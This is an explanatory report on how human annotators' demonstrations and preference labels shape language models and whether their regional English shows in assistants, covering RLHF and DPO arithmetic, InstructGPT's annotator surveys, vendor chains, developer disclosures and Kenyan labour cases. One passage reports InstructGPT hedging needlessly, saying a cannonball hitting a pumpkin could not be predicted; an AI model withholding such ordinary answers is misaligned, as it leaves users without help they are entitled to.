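# Where AI annotators work, and whether their English and values show in AI models

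## How human labels are made and how they shape a language model

AI assistants such as ChatGPT are language models, which are programs that estimate how likely each possible next word in a text is. Companies first train a model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and then adjust it with a far smaller amount of data that people called annotators produce for the purpose. Annotators write sample answers, judge which of two answers is better, and mark texts that are violent or hateful. Many of them live in Kenya, the Philippines, India, Venezuela or the United States. They seldom work for the AI developer. Instead, outside firms called vendors recruit and manage them.

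Annotators' judgments are used to train language models, so people have asked whether the models also pick up the annotators' English and values. The best-known version of this idea, called the regional-English hypothesis in this report, is that assistants overuse certain words, especially "delve", because those words are common in the English of the annotators' countries. Whether this could be true depends a good deal on which labels are used in training, and when.

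### From base model to assistant

OpenAI described the whole process for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). InstructGPT is an old model, but training on people's preferences is still the dominant way to shape what models do, as Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) note in *BA-DPO*.

The process starts from a base model, which has learned only to predict text. For InstructGPT, this was GPT-3. OpenAI's summary *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022) gives an example in which GPT-3, asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, replied with four similar requests about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. This list was a plausible continuation because, as Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios'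 *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), the model was predicting how the text would continue if it appeared on a random webpage.

Annotators then write demonstrations, which are answers for the model to imitate. For the moon prompt, an annotator might write two plain sentences saying that astronauts flew there in a rocket and walked around. The developer trains the base model to predict those sentences word by word, as it learned to predict webpages. InstructGPT's training set had about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations. A model trained this way answers the request instead of adding to the list.

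The model's answers still vary in quality, so it produces several answers to the moon prompt and an annotator ranks them. One answer might be clear, another might use the phrase "lunar module", and a third might digress into gravity. InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine answers at a time, for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, and each pair yields a preference label, a judgment that one answer is better than the other. These judgments are noisy, since two annotators agreed about 73% of the time.

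People cannot rank answers fast enough to steer training directly, so the developer trains a reward model. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, which is higher for answers that annotators would probably favour. In the last stage, the assistant answers about 31,000 more prompts that have no human labels. The reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A later method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the assistant on the preference labels in one step. Both methods are forms of feedback training, and the resulting model is called a tuned model.

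InstructGPT's answer to the moon prompt began, "People went to the moon, and they took pictures of what they saw". The model composed that sentence, and no annotator had to write it first. Annotators' rankings of other sentences had made sentences like it more likely.

### The arithmetic of preference

Feedback training usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for choices between two things that dates from 1952. Each answer has a reward r. The chance that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference:

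P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to both rewards doesn't change the probabilities. Training a reward model means looking for the rewards that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

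A companion formula, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) use in *Direct Preference Optimization* to derive their method, describes the tuned model that feedback training aims at:

P_tuned(answer) ∝ P_reference(answer) × exp(r(answer) / β)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and rescaling makes the probabilities of all answers add up to one. The reference model is the model before feedback training. It has normally already learned from demonstrations, although people often loosely call it the base model. The difference matters when comparing a base model with a tuned one to find out which training stage caused a change. The number β limits how far the tuned model can move from the reference. A large β keeps exp(r/β) close to 1, so the tuned model stays close to the reference, while a small β lets the reward dominate.

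Because the formula multiplies the reference model's probabilities, an answer that model would almost never write remains very unlikely unless its reward is enormous. Feedback training mostly changes how likely the model is to give answers it could already write. OpenAI similarly said that the whole procedure "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. The procedure used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training.

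The multiplication can also turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose two answers differ by one word and are equally likely under the reference model, and annotators' liking for the word adds 0.05 to the reward. Annotators would choose the answer with the word about 51 times in 100, a preference too small to notice by watching them work. InstructGPT's β was 0.02, and exp(0.05/0.02) is about 12, so under the formula the tuned model would write that answer about twelve times as often as the other. Real training may not reach that ratio, and a reward model may well fail to learn such a slight preference. Still, a tuned model's heavy use of a word does not show that its annotators strongly preferred it.

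### Preference labels and safety labels

Unlike a preference label, a safety label marks a text as harmful, or as belonging to a category of harm such as sexual content or violence. The obvious use for such labels is to train a filter, a classifier that runs alongside the assistant and catches harmful text. OpenAI listed "content filters for detecting unsafe completions" among the safeguards around InstructGPT, separately from the model itself. Because a filter doesn't write text, its annotators' English can't show in it.

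The same person may do both jobs in one sitting, which helps explain the confusion. Ouyang and colleagues had their annotators score each answer from 1 to 7, tick boxes for violent content, harmful advice or denigration of a protected group, and then rank the answers. They used only the rankings to train the reward model.

Public debate often confuses safety labelling with the work that teaches an assistant how to write. The well-known work that Kenyan annotators did for OpenAI through the vendor Sama was safety labelling, so it is weak evidence about where an assistant's vocabulary came from. Safety labels can still affect an assistant indirectly. A developer can use a filter trained on them to clean the text that a base model learns from, and Ouyang and colleagues cite earlier work in which efforts to reduce toxicity made models worse at handling text from under-represented groups. Annotators'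 sense of what is offensive could matter a good deal in that filtering, but the effect would mainly be missing topics and dialects, and it is hard to see how it would make an assistant favour the word "delve".

### From developer to annotator

A proper test of the regional-English hypothesis would identify who made a given model's preference labels and where they lived. This is hard to find out because developers contract with vendors for labels. A vendor either runs an office with staff or posts tasks on an online platform, where annotators work as independent contractors and are paid per task.

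The fullest recent survey of these arrangements comes from SOMO, a Dutch non-profit that studies multinational companies. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, published in March 2026, Silva identified at least 30 intermediaries that supply Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon appeared to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Some intermediaries, such as Appen, TELUS Digital and Sama, are outsourcing firms that hire or contract workers to serve a client. Others, such as Clickworker, Mercor and Scale AI, are crowdwork platforms. Silva used press reports, union statements and company publications but had no access to the contracts, so the true number is probably higher. The survey also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, whose assistants are often discussed in the argument about language.

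Twenty of the 30 intermediaries have their headquarters in the United States, but many of these firms recruit worldwide and much of the labour takes place in poorer countries. The work sometimes passes through more than one company before it reaches an annotator. Microsoft's own crowdwork system connects to Appen, Clickworker and other vendors. According to Tech Policy Press, some contracts pass through subsidiaries in India or the Philippines, or through shell companies in tax havens. There may also be no paperwork to check, since GIZ (2026), the German development agency, found that many data workers in South and Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa have no written terms of employment.

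Annotators often cannot supply the missing information either. The journalist Tatiana Dias spent a year mapping the platforms. Her *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (2026) describes projects identified by a nickname rather than the client's name, and non-disclosure agreements that workers must often sign before they begin. Vendors know where annotators are, because they pay by country. One project that collected photographs and videos of identity documents offered $25 to Americans, $9 to Brazilians and $7 to Indians, Filipinos and Mexicans. But the firms keep annotators' locations to themselves, and Silva reports that Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they had used.

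Annotation work also moves between vendors. A single client can account for as much as 48% of a vendor's revenue, while the client uses several vendors and can switch among them. Google ended its contract with Appen in 2024, when it provided roughly 30% of Appen's revenue. It cited efficiency and said the work would go to "new suppliers". In 2025 it cut ties with Scale AI after Meta bought 49% of that company. *Labor Power and the Role of Subcontracting in the AI Economy* (Ahmad, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 Kenyan data workers lost their jobs when Meta ended a contract with Sama. Two versions of the same assistant, a year apart, may depend on the judgments of people on different continents, and an outsider would have no way to tell.

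### How annotators' habits could reach the model

Annotators shape a model most directly through demonstrations, because the model imitates sentences they wrote themselves. InstructGPT had little such text to learn from. Its demonstrations averaged 38 tokens (words or pieces of words) when contractors had written the prompt and 88 when a customer had. They totalled about 620,000 tokens, roughly the length of one very long novel. Half of the demonstrations on contractors' prompts had 18 tokens or fewer, which leaves little room for a distinctive prose style, although the model was trained on the full set 16 times.

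Annotators can influence a model more broadly through their preferences. What English they like to read matters here, and it need not match the English they write. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue on philosophical grounds that the make-up of the annotator group may significantly influence a model, and that too uniform a group will narrow it. Ferrara and colleagues tested how a shared preference passes into a model. They signed each answer in a set of pairs with a first name and had 60 simulated annotators vote, with a built-in bias towards women's names equal to about 1.0 of reward. The model signed with a woman's name half of the time before training and 96% of the time after DPO.

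Their mathematics also implies that a model can absorb only the preferences annotators share. The votes can reveal that one annotator likes a feature more than the others do, but the model cannot reproduce that individual preference because it is never told which annotator is judging. A regional habit would therefore have to be widespread among the annotators, which is more plausible when a vendor hires in one country than in twenty. If the model did absorb the habit, the developer could not use the votes to tell it from good writing, since a shared bias and a shared response to real quality produce the same choices.

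The results with real annotators are less dramatic. In a public dataset of judgments by 227 people, longer answers and answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, each won about 73% of the relevant comparisons. DPO lengthened two models' answers by 96 and 68 tokens but barely changed how often they used formatting, even though the models' internal scores reflected the preference for it. A preference shared by annotators can therefore have almost no effect on a model's output, and the experimenters do not claim to know in advance which preferences will carry over. They suggest next testing a dataset that identifies its annotators and covers a social attribute, such as a persona or a language variety. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) also suggests that standard feedback training magnifies small stylistic quirks in preference data, but it too concerns style in general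 and not the English of any country.

Preference labels can also reflect the instructions annotators receive and the output of other models. InstructGPT hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected the cause was their own instructions, which told annotators to reward humility about what one knows. Rafailov and colleagues mention preference labels that a language model writes from a set of guidelines, and Dias found Brazilian workers on a content-checking job for Meta who used ChatGPT to get through 40 posts an hour. An annotator who does this passes ChatGPT's habits on to the model trained on those labels.

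The main rival to the regional-English hypothesis is a simpler explanation. It holds that the model and the annotator write alike because both learned formal English from similar texts, not because the model picked it up from the annotator. A base model is trained on textbooks, reports and encyclopaedias, among other texts, and an annotator who went to school in Nairobi or Manila may have learned to write from the same sorts of books. Tuning pushes the model towards one careful, explanatory register out of the many it can produce, so it uses the words typical of that register more often.

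The general effects of feedback training give this some support. Tuned models write more predictable text than their base models, and *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites work that traces the narrowing partly to annotators' liking for familiar text. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a finding that training on demonstrations preserves variety while DPO reduces it. Annotators' location hardly matters if they all favour the same standard formal prose, but the regional-English hypothesis becomes plausible again if Nigerian annotators find familiar what American annotators find stilted. If the same base model were tuned on labels from another country under the same instructions, the regional-English hypothesis predicts that its favourite words would change, while the shared-source explanation predicts that they would stay much the same.

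## What AI developers have disclosed about their annotators

To run that comparison, a researcher would need to know which country's annotators tuned which model. Developers know this, or could ask their vendors, but they publish almost nothing useful about it for current models. The most detailed figures on nationality are several years old and come from two voluntary surveys that OpenAI ran among its own annotators, with 40 responses in total.

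### Two small surveys

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using an early version of the method that later produced InstructGPT. Their annotators, who came from the freelancing site Upwork and the vendors Scale AI and Lionbridge, compared about 65,000 pairs of summaries. Twenty-one annotators answered an optional, anonymous survey, in which 45% gave their nationality as American and 30% as Filipino. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 people through Upwork and Scale AI, the company behind the annotation platform Remotasks. Of the 19 who answered a similar survey, 17% were American, 22% Filipino and 22% Bangladeshi.

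These percentages stand for very few people. The 2020 figures fit 20 answers to the nationality question and the InstructGPT figures fit 18, so a few respondents probably skipped it. Counted that way, the full lists are:

| Nationality | Summarisation project (2020) | InstructGPT (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| American | 9 | 3 |
| Filipino | 6 | 4 |
| Bangladeshi | 0 | 4 |
| Indian | 1 | 1 |
| One person each | South African, Serbian, British, Turkish | Albanian, Brazilian, Canadian, Colombian, Uruguayan, Zimbabwean |

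Neither list contains a Nigerian or a Kenyan, and the only African nationals are one South African and one Zimbabwean. This is only weak evidence against the idea that InstructGPT learned its vocabulary from Nigerian or Kenyan annotators, because about half the team did not answer. If four of the 40 annotators had been Nigerian, and the 18 who gave a nationality were a random sample of the team, the survey would have missed all four about 8% of the time. With two Nigerians, it would have missed both about 30% of the time. But people who volunteer for a survey aren't a random sample. OpenAI also counted people, not labels, so one very busy annotator could have shaped the model more than three occasional ones.

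OpenAI's description of the InstructGPT team is a little misleading. Ouyang and colleagues write that their annotators mostly come from the United States or Southeast Asia, yet Americans and Filipinos make up only 7 of the 18. Ten of the 19 respondents gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian, but the published categories include no South Asian one, so the Bangladeshis are probably among those ten. The distinction between Bangladeshis and Filipinos matters for studying varieties of English, because English reached Bangladesh through British rule and the Philippines through American rule.

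Seventeen of the 19 respondents for InstructGPT and 18 of the 21 in 2020 were university graduates. They may well have shared a taste for formal prose that came more from their education than their nationality, which would fit the shared-source explanation.

### How OpenAI chose and instructed the InstructGPT team

Candidates for the InstructGPT work took four tests. They flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers, and OpenAI compared both sets of judgments with its researchers' own. They also wrote answers to delicate prompts, with the researchers scoring each answer out of 7, and said which topics or cultural groups they could recognise sensitive speech for. OpenAI wanted a team that could do this for many groups but, for legal reasons, could not hire by demographic criteria. Successful candidates generally agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time and scored at least 6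 for writing, though OpenAI treated these cutoffs as soft and made the final choice subjectively. The 75% cutoff was high given that OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time in the summarisation project.

The annotators then worked from written instructions and could ask the researchers about hard cases in a shared chat room. One instruction, on "internationality", was that an answer shouldn't assume that "football" means the American game or that "the president" is the president of the United States. OpenAI published this in its instructions for the final evaluation. It revised the instructions throughout the project, so the annotators who produced the training data may have worked from different wording.

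All this should have reduced the effect of regional norms about content on the rankings. For example, a candidate might normally agree with the researchers on 85% of rankings but, because of where they grew up, disagree on every ranking of jokes about religion. If such jokes made up a fifth of the test, overall agreement would fall to 68%, and OpenAI would probably have rejected the candidate. The instructions and the chat room would still have encouraged anyone with such views who passed to rank as the researchers did.

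The screening could not have caught a slight preference for a word, and the researchers would have had no reason to look for one. In the earlier example, annotators chose the answer with the favoured word about 51 times in 100. That habit would change a candidate's agreement with the researchers by about one percentage point at most, while luck alone would typically change the score on a test of 100 rankings by about four points.

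The instructions also left room for taste. Annotators were to favour clear language and mark down rambling answers, but those criteria don't determine whether "delve into" is better than "look at". In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. The summarisation team's list of six qualities, in rough order of importance, put style last and defined it only as matching the style of the original post. Annotators scoring summaries for coherence also had to consider whether the text was "free of English errors", and a phrase that is standard in Manila might look like an error to someone in Ohio.

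This argument needs some caution because researchers read the candidates' writing tests and may have rejected people whose English seemed odd to them. But any such rejections would have affected the demonstrations more than the preference labels, which depend on the English that annotators like to read.

OpenAI also tested whether its reward model had learned only the tastes of particular annotators. It divided the team into five groups, trained a reward model on four and tested its predictions on the fifth, repeating this for each group. The models predicted the choices of annotators outside the training data 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for those in it, so most of what they learned was common to the team. The test could not show whether people in general shared those preferences, and it would not have detected a liking for a particular word if the whole team had it. A separate group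 of annotators, whom OpenAI had not screened, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original team, but they came from the same vendors.

### Whose judgment annotators are meant to give

OpenAI's researchers said openly that they wanted annotators to apply the researchers' standards. They listed their own preferences among those that shaped InstructGPT, since they wrote the instructions and answered annotators' questions. They also listed the preferences of OpenAI's customers, who supplied most of the prompts for the rankings and had joined through a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees.

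In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) calls this role "extension". The annotators stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every answer, and the designers can overrule them whenever they disagree. Coyne contrasts this with "authority", where annotators have a say because they represent the public. That would require a random or representative group, and a developer willing to accept its decisions. Coyne argues that a developer can't have both, because selecting people who agree with the designers removes the independence that would give their decisions authority.

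In an extension design, a regional norm that shows up in the finished model is a failure of quality control, whereas it would be intended if the annotators represented a public. The four Filipinos in the InstructGPT survey were not there to represent the Philippines, and Ouyang and colleagues do not claim that their annotators were the right source of preferences.

In Coyne's remaining category, "evidence", annotators help the designers find something out, such as whether an answer is harmful or would offend a community. Coyne puts Anthropic's 2022 work on feedback training in this category. Anthropic let its annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". It chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and did not filter them by agreement with its researchers. Other things being equal, regional norms about content were more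 likely to survive in that project than in InstructGPT.

This contrast is not absolute, though. Anthropic discussed hard cases with its annotators on Slack, which would have passed on some of its researchers' views. OpenAI told its annotators to make sure that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, but did not make clear whose idea of harm should count. Coyne thinks an annotator might reasonably have followed company policy, personal conviction or community standards. Where the instructions did not cover a case, annotators would have had to rely on their own norms, even if they had been carefully selected.

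### What developers disclose about current models

Nothing as detailed as the InstructGPT survey is available for the leading assistants of 2025 and 2026. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an annual scoring of AI companies by university researchers, is the broadest check of what companies disclose. The average score across 13 companies was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, and training data was among the subjects on which they disclosed least. Some of the fall may be because the researchers substantially revised the questions for 2025.

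Three of the index's questions concern people who create training data. The first covers where a company gets this data, the second covers the instructions it gives, and the third covers the workers' pay, protections and location. For location, a company only has to name each country where at least a quarter of the workers for a main source live. It can even earn the point for the third question by stating that it doesn't know its suppliers' labour practices. OpenAI and Anthropic both scored zero on all three questions.

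OpenAI's entry covers its models o3 and o4-mini. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the company's answer to each of the three questions is "Not disclosed". Next to the real answers, the report prints invented examples of answers that would earn a point. One of these examples, which is easy to mistake for a disclosure by OpenAI, describes a vendor with workers in Kenya who earn 15,000 shillings a month.

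Anthropic has disclosed slightly more. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which covers Claude 4, Anthropic gets human-made data from its own teams and "a variety of third party data generation vendors", and treats further details as proprietary. Its system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's training and testing, says workers on outside platforms do preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke bad behaviour). Anthropic promises to use only platforms that share its belief in "fair and ethical compensation". It doesn't name a wage or a country, but the index team credited it with disclosing significant information about labour protections, including wellbeing standards for vendors.

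The same promise appears in the later system card for Claude Opus 4.8, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a website that compares companies' policies. Anthropic says there that the standards are in its procurement contracts, but the card does not reproduce them. The promise commits Anthropic to some idea of fairness, but an outsider can't check it without knowing the pay or the local cost of living.

An accidental leak connected Surge AI, one of Anthropic's vendors, with Claude. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a spreadsheet, reportedly made by Surge AI, that listed websites annotators working on Claude should use or avoid. The spreadsheet was in a publicly accessible Google Drive folder until Business Insider pointed it out. The list doesn't show where the annotators lived.

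In 2025, Google and Meta refused to tell SOMO which annotation services they had used. Both have also become less reliable about publishing technical documentation. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model, and that Google was so late with its documents for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers questioned it. Missing reports matter here because they can include details about annotators. OpenAI published its nationality figures in the appendix of a technical paper.

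The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on a standard template. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is seven pages long and covers human-made data in two sentences, under "Other sources of data". OpenAI writes that it and its vendors create data to improve the model on many tasks, and that it worked with "experienced professionals" on examples of real office work, which is consistent with the wider move towards specialist annotators. The summary gives no vendor names, countries or rates of pay, and the template has no fields for them.

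Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) uses the same template for its Gemini 3 Pro models. Anthropic had not filed a summary by about mid-2026, according to the blogger Maynard, and instead described its training data in a paragraph of prose. The law gives developers until August 2027 to file summaries for models that were on the European market before August 2025, while newer models need one now.

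*GPAI Training Transparency*, the Dublin-based AI Accountability Lab's review of 80 summaries, found vague and missing information. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026 and may improve what companies write, but even complete answers to the current questions would not include where annotators live.

### AI models that label answers for other models

A growing share of the judging may not involve annotators. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model ranks the answers. Coyne cites early studies in which this roughly matched or beat human feedback on standard tests, and it costs much less. In one version, Constitutional AI, the designers write a set of principles and a model judges which answers follow them. The model still has to interpret a word like "harmful" in each case, drawing on the text it was trained on.

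No developer has published a figure showing how far AI judgments have replaced human ones. OpenAI lists human-generated text and synthetic data, which AI models produce, among the data used to build GPT-5.2, but does not give the share of either. Anthropic told the index team that its sources of synthetic data and its purposes in using them were proprietary. The Opus 4.8 system card still lists preference selection among the jobs that people do for Anthropic, but human labels could make up most of its preference data or only a small part.

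Replacing human labels with synthetic data makes the regional-English hypothesis harder to test, because a model can pass on habits it learned from people who stopped working years ago. OpenAI names GPT-5, its o-series and the GPT-4 family among the models that generated synthetic data for GPT-5.2. If a GPT-4 model overused a word because its annotators liked it, GPT-5.2 could pick up the word from that model's text, even if none of GPT-5.2's own annotators favored it. The same could happen if the GPT-4 model had learned the word from textbooks. OpenAI does not disclose how much of this text it used or whether it filtered out such habits, so this route is possible but not established. Even a complete list of where GPT-5.2's annotators lived might therefore fail to identify the people whose English influenced the model.

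### The size of the workforce

There is no agreed count of annotators worldwide, and developers do not publish the numbers needed to produce one. Any count also depends on who is included. An online platform can report how many people have registered, but some of them never get a task and others have accounts on several platforms. Counting only people paid in the past month would give a much smaller figure, and counting only those who live mainly on the work would give a smaller one still.

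Figures for online work in general don't solve the problem. Fairwork (2025), a project that rates working conditions on online platforms, studies "cloudwork", which is any remote work found through such a platform. The platforms it rates include the annotation vendor Appen, but also Upwork and the translation company Translated. A count of cloudworkers would therefore include many translators and other freelancers who have never labelled anything for an AI company, and it would miss annotators who work in the offices of outsourcing firms such as Sama.

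The worldwide number of annotators has limited bearing on the question of language, because much annotation, such as outlining cars in street photographs, doesn't affect how an assistant writes. OpenAI needed only about 40 people to write InstructGPT's demonstrations and rank its answers.

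## Reporting and court records from Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines

Because developers disclose so little, most of what outsiders know about particular countries comes from journalists, court cases and annotators who have spoken publicly. A reporter who has read a contract or a payslip can establish who paid for what, but a court filing contains allegations, at least until a judge rules on them, and an annotator may describe a task accurately without knowing which company wanted it. Reporters have seen contracts for work in Kenya, but the evidence about Nigeria, which matters most to the argument about "delve", is mostly inference.

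### Sama's work for OpenAI

The strongest evidence concerns a fairly small job that Sama did for OpenAI in Kenya. Perrigo's TIME investigation, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023), drew on interviews with four Sama employees and hundreds of pages of internal documents from the two companies, including payslips. In late 2021, OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total, to have descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence labeled. Around three dozen people did the work, with one team for each subject. OpenAI began sending text in November 2021, and Sama delivered its last batch of labels in March 2022, eight months before the contracts were due to end.

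The passages ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000. Much of the text seemed to come from the worst parts of the internet, and some of it described child abuse, torture or suicide in graphic detail. OpenAI wanted the labelled passages to train a filter. It confirmed to TIME that Sama's staff had contributed to such a tool, which it later built into ChatGPT, and said the work had also helped remove toxic text from training data.

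The Kenyan teams produced safety labels, and nothing in Perrigo's account suggests that they wrote answers for ChatGPT or chose between answers it had written. They are also unlikely to have influenced the prose of InstructGPT, because when OpenAI presented it in January 2022, Sama's teams had been working for two or three months, and on a different task.

Regional norms could still have affected what the filter blocked. In early March 2022, a Sama employee was labelling an erotic story in which a character is raped but later begins to reciprocate. She asked OpenAI's researchers whether this counted as sexual violence. Perrigo found no reply in the document, and OpenAI declined to comment. The researchers may usually have answered such questions and so settled the hard cases themselves. If they didn't, the annotators had to rely on their own sense of consent, and a filter trained on their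 labels might treat some stories differently from one trained on American annotators' labels.

The companies and the employees disagree about pay. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. According to three employees, the most junior annotators earned a basic 21,000 Kenyan shillings a month (about $170), plus a bonus of around $70 because the material was explicit. Perrigo calculates that they took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax, and that the senior staff who checked their work could earn up to $2. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52 an hour. Sama put the range at $1.46 to $3.74 but wouldn't say which jobs paid the higher amounts. It said the $12.50 also had to cover premises, benefits, quality checkers and team leaders.

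Sama and its employees also disagree about the workload. Three employees said Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said 70. As a rough check, OpenAI put the eventual value of the contracts at about $150,000, which at $12.50 an hour would cover 12,000 hours, or about 1,330 shifts. The teams would have labelled about 93,000 passages at Sama's rate, and between 200,000 and 330,000 at the rate the employees gave. Perrigo reports that OpenAI sent "tens of thousands" of snippets, which fits Sama's figure better. But several people may have labelled the same passage, and the employees may not have reached the target they described.

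All four employees said the work had scarred them mentally and that counselling was rare and unhelpful. Sama replied that workers could see licensed therapists at any time, individually or in groups. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and had understood that workers could refuse tasks without penalty. It said Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support.

Sama's relationship with OpenAI ended over a different project, in which Sama began collecting sexual and violent images for OpenAI in February 2022. It delivered a sample of 1,400 images, for which OpenAI paid $787.50. According to a billing document, some carried OpenAI's internal code for child sexual abuse. Sama said that OpenAI had added illegal categories after the work began, and that it cancelled all its work for OpenAI after its East African staff objected. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it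 had never wanted the illegal images and had not opened them. Sama's managers instead told employees that the work was ending because TIME had just published an article about Sama's work for Facebook. Three days after that article, Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the company would be "winding down the OpenAI work".

In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop all language work and content moderation by March and concentrate on labelling images and video. If it kept to that plan, it probably hasn't supplied preference labels for any assistant trained since.

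### Later work in Kenya

Other companies continued to offer Kenyans work with text. Musau (2024), in *Remotasks users unable to access popular online gig site*, reports that Scale AI's platform Remotasks offered them copywriting, media labelling and "AI model training". Copywriting means writing English prose, and "AI model training" could well include ranking a chatbot's answers. Musau names no client or model, but Scale's clients included OpenAI and Meta, so it is reasonable to suspect that some Kenyans made preference labels for a well-known assistant.

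Some workers moved between very different jobs. Okinyi (2024), in *Impact of Remotasks' Closure on Kenyan Workers*, writes as a former Remotasks worker who had also been a content moderator and data labeller at Sama. "Kenyan annotators" is too broad a category to help much in explaining a model's style, because it includes people who filter abuse one year and do quite different tasks the next.

Recent testimony also covers work very different from ranking answers. For the 404 Media article *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, Koebler (2026) interviewed Michael Geoffrey Asia, who spent eight hours a day annotating pornographic video frame by frame. Asia then started a second job writing messages as AI sex chatbots to people he suspected were in the United States, while an algorithm assigned his personas. Users of an AI product were therefore reading English written by a Kenyan. A company could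 train a model on conversations like these, but no evidence connects Asia's messages to the training of a general assistant.

Asia is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, which had about 800 members in October 2025 according to AFP's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025). The Nairobi-based association campaigns for better pay and mental health care and against strict non-disclosure agreements. Its vice-president, Ephantus Kanyugi, described outlining wounds in photographs of dead people to train an AI system to write autopsy reports. Koebler found that nearly everyone he spoke to in Kenya had done labelling or moderation or knew someone who had. He was there for a conference on AI and journalism, so the people he spoke to, who included his Uber driver, weren't a typical sample of Kenyans.

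Weaker non-disclosure agreements would help with the question of language too, since annotators could then say whether they had been ranking chatbot answers.

Sama itself kept working for Meta. When Meta ended the contract mentioned earlier, Sama announced on 16 April 2026 that 1,108 people in Nairobi would lose their jobs (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026). Many of them had been training AI systems, according to Booth (2026), and the Oversight Lab, an advocacy group, said they had six days' notice. A month earlier, press reports had described Kenyan annotators who had to watch footage from Meta's smart glasses of people having sex or using the toilet. One worker, Grace, told Tech Policy Press that Meta "had cleared all the queues" around midnight on the day of an exposé, and that no more tasks arrived.

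Sama said it had tried to keep the contract. WeeTracker's *How Losing One Client Suddenly Collapsed 1000+ Jobs In Kenya’s AI Hub* describes Meta as Sama's biggest client. This kind of video annotation offers little support for the idea that annotators' regional English shows in AI models.

### The Kenyan lawsuits

The court cases are mostly about moderating content on Facebook and bear only indirectly on AI assistants. Daniel Motaung, a South African, came to Nairobi in 2019 to work for Sama. He claims that Sama advertised the job under misleading titles such as "call centre agent" and did not warn applicants about disturbing content, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary, *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)*. Doctors later diagnosed him with post-traumatic stress disorder and severe depression. He tried to form a trade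 union, and Sama dismissed him soon afterwards.

Motaung sued Sama and Meta in Nairobi's Employment and Labour Relations Court in May 2022, alleging human trafficking, union busting and unreasonable working conditions. Sama denies the allegations and says it dismissed him for bullying and coercing colleagues. Meta says it never employed him, and at first it also argued that a Kenyan court could not try a company not registered in Kenya.

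A second case followed when Sama closed its moderation centre. It dismissed more than 180 moderators in January 2023, and 43 of them went to court that March. They allege that Sama made them redundant to punish them for organising, and that Meta told Majorel, the outsourcing firm that took over the contract, not to hire anyone from Sama. More claimants joined, and ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* reported that by 2024 about 185 were seeking $1.6 billion in compensation.

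The moderators have won preliminary rulings. In an interim ruling in June 2023, Judge Byram Ongaya found that Facebook was their "true employer", according to *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023) by Foxglove, a British campaign group that supports the claimants. The two sides agreed to mediation that August but did not reach a settlement. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal held that Meta could be sued in Kenya in both cases. Meta told DW that it requires its partners to provide industry-leading conditions, and Sama said it had followed local labour law and offered mental health services.

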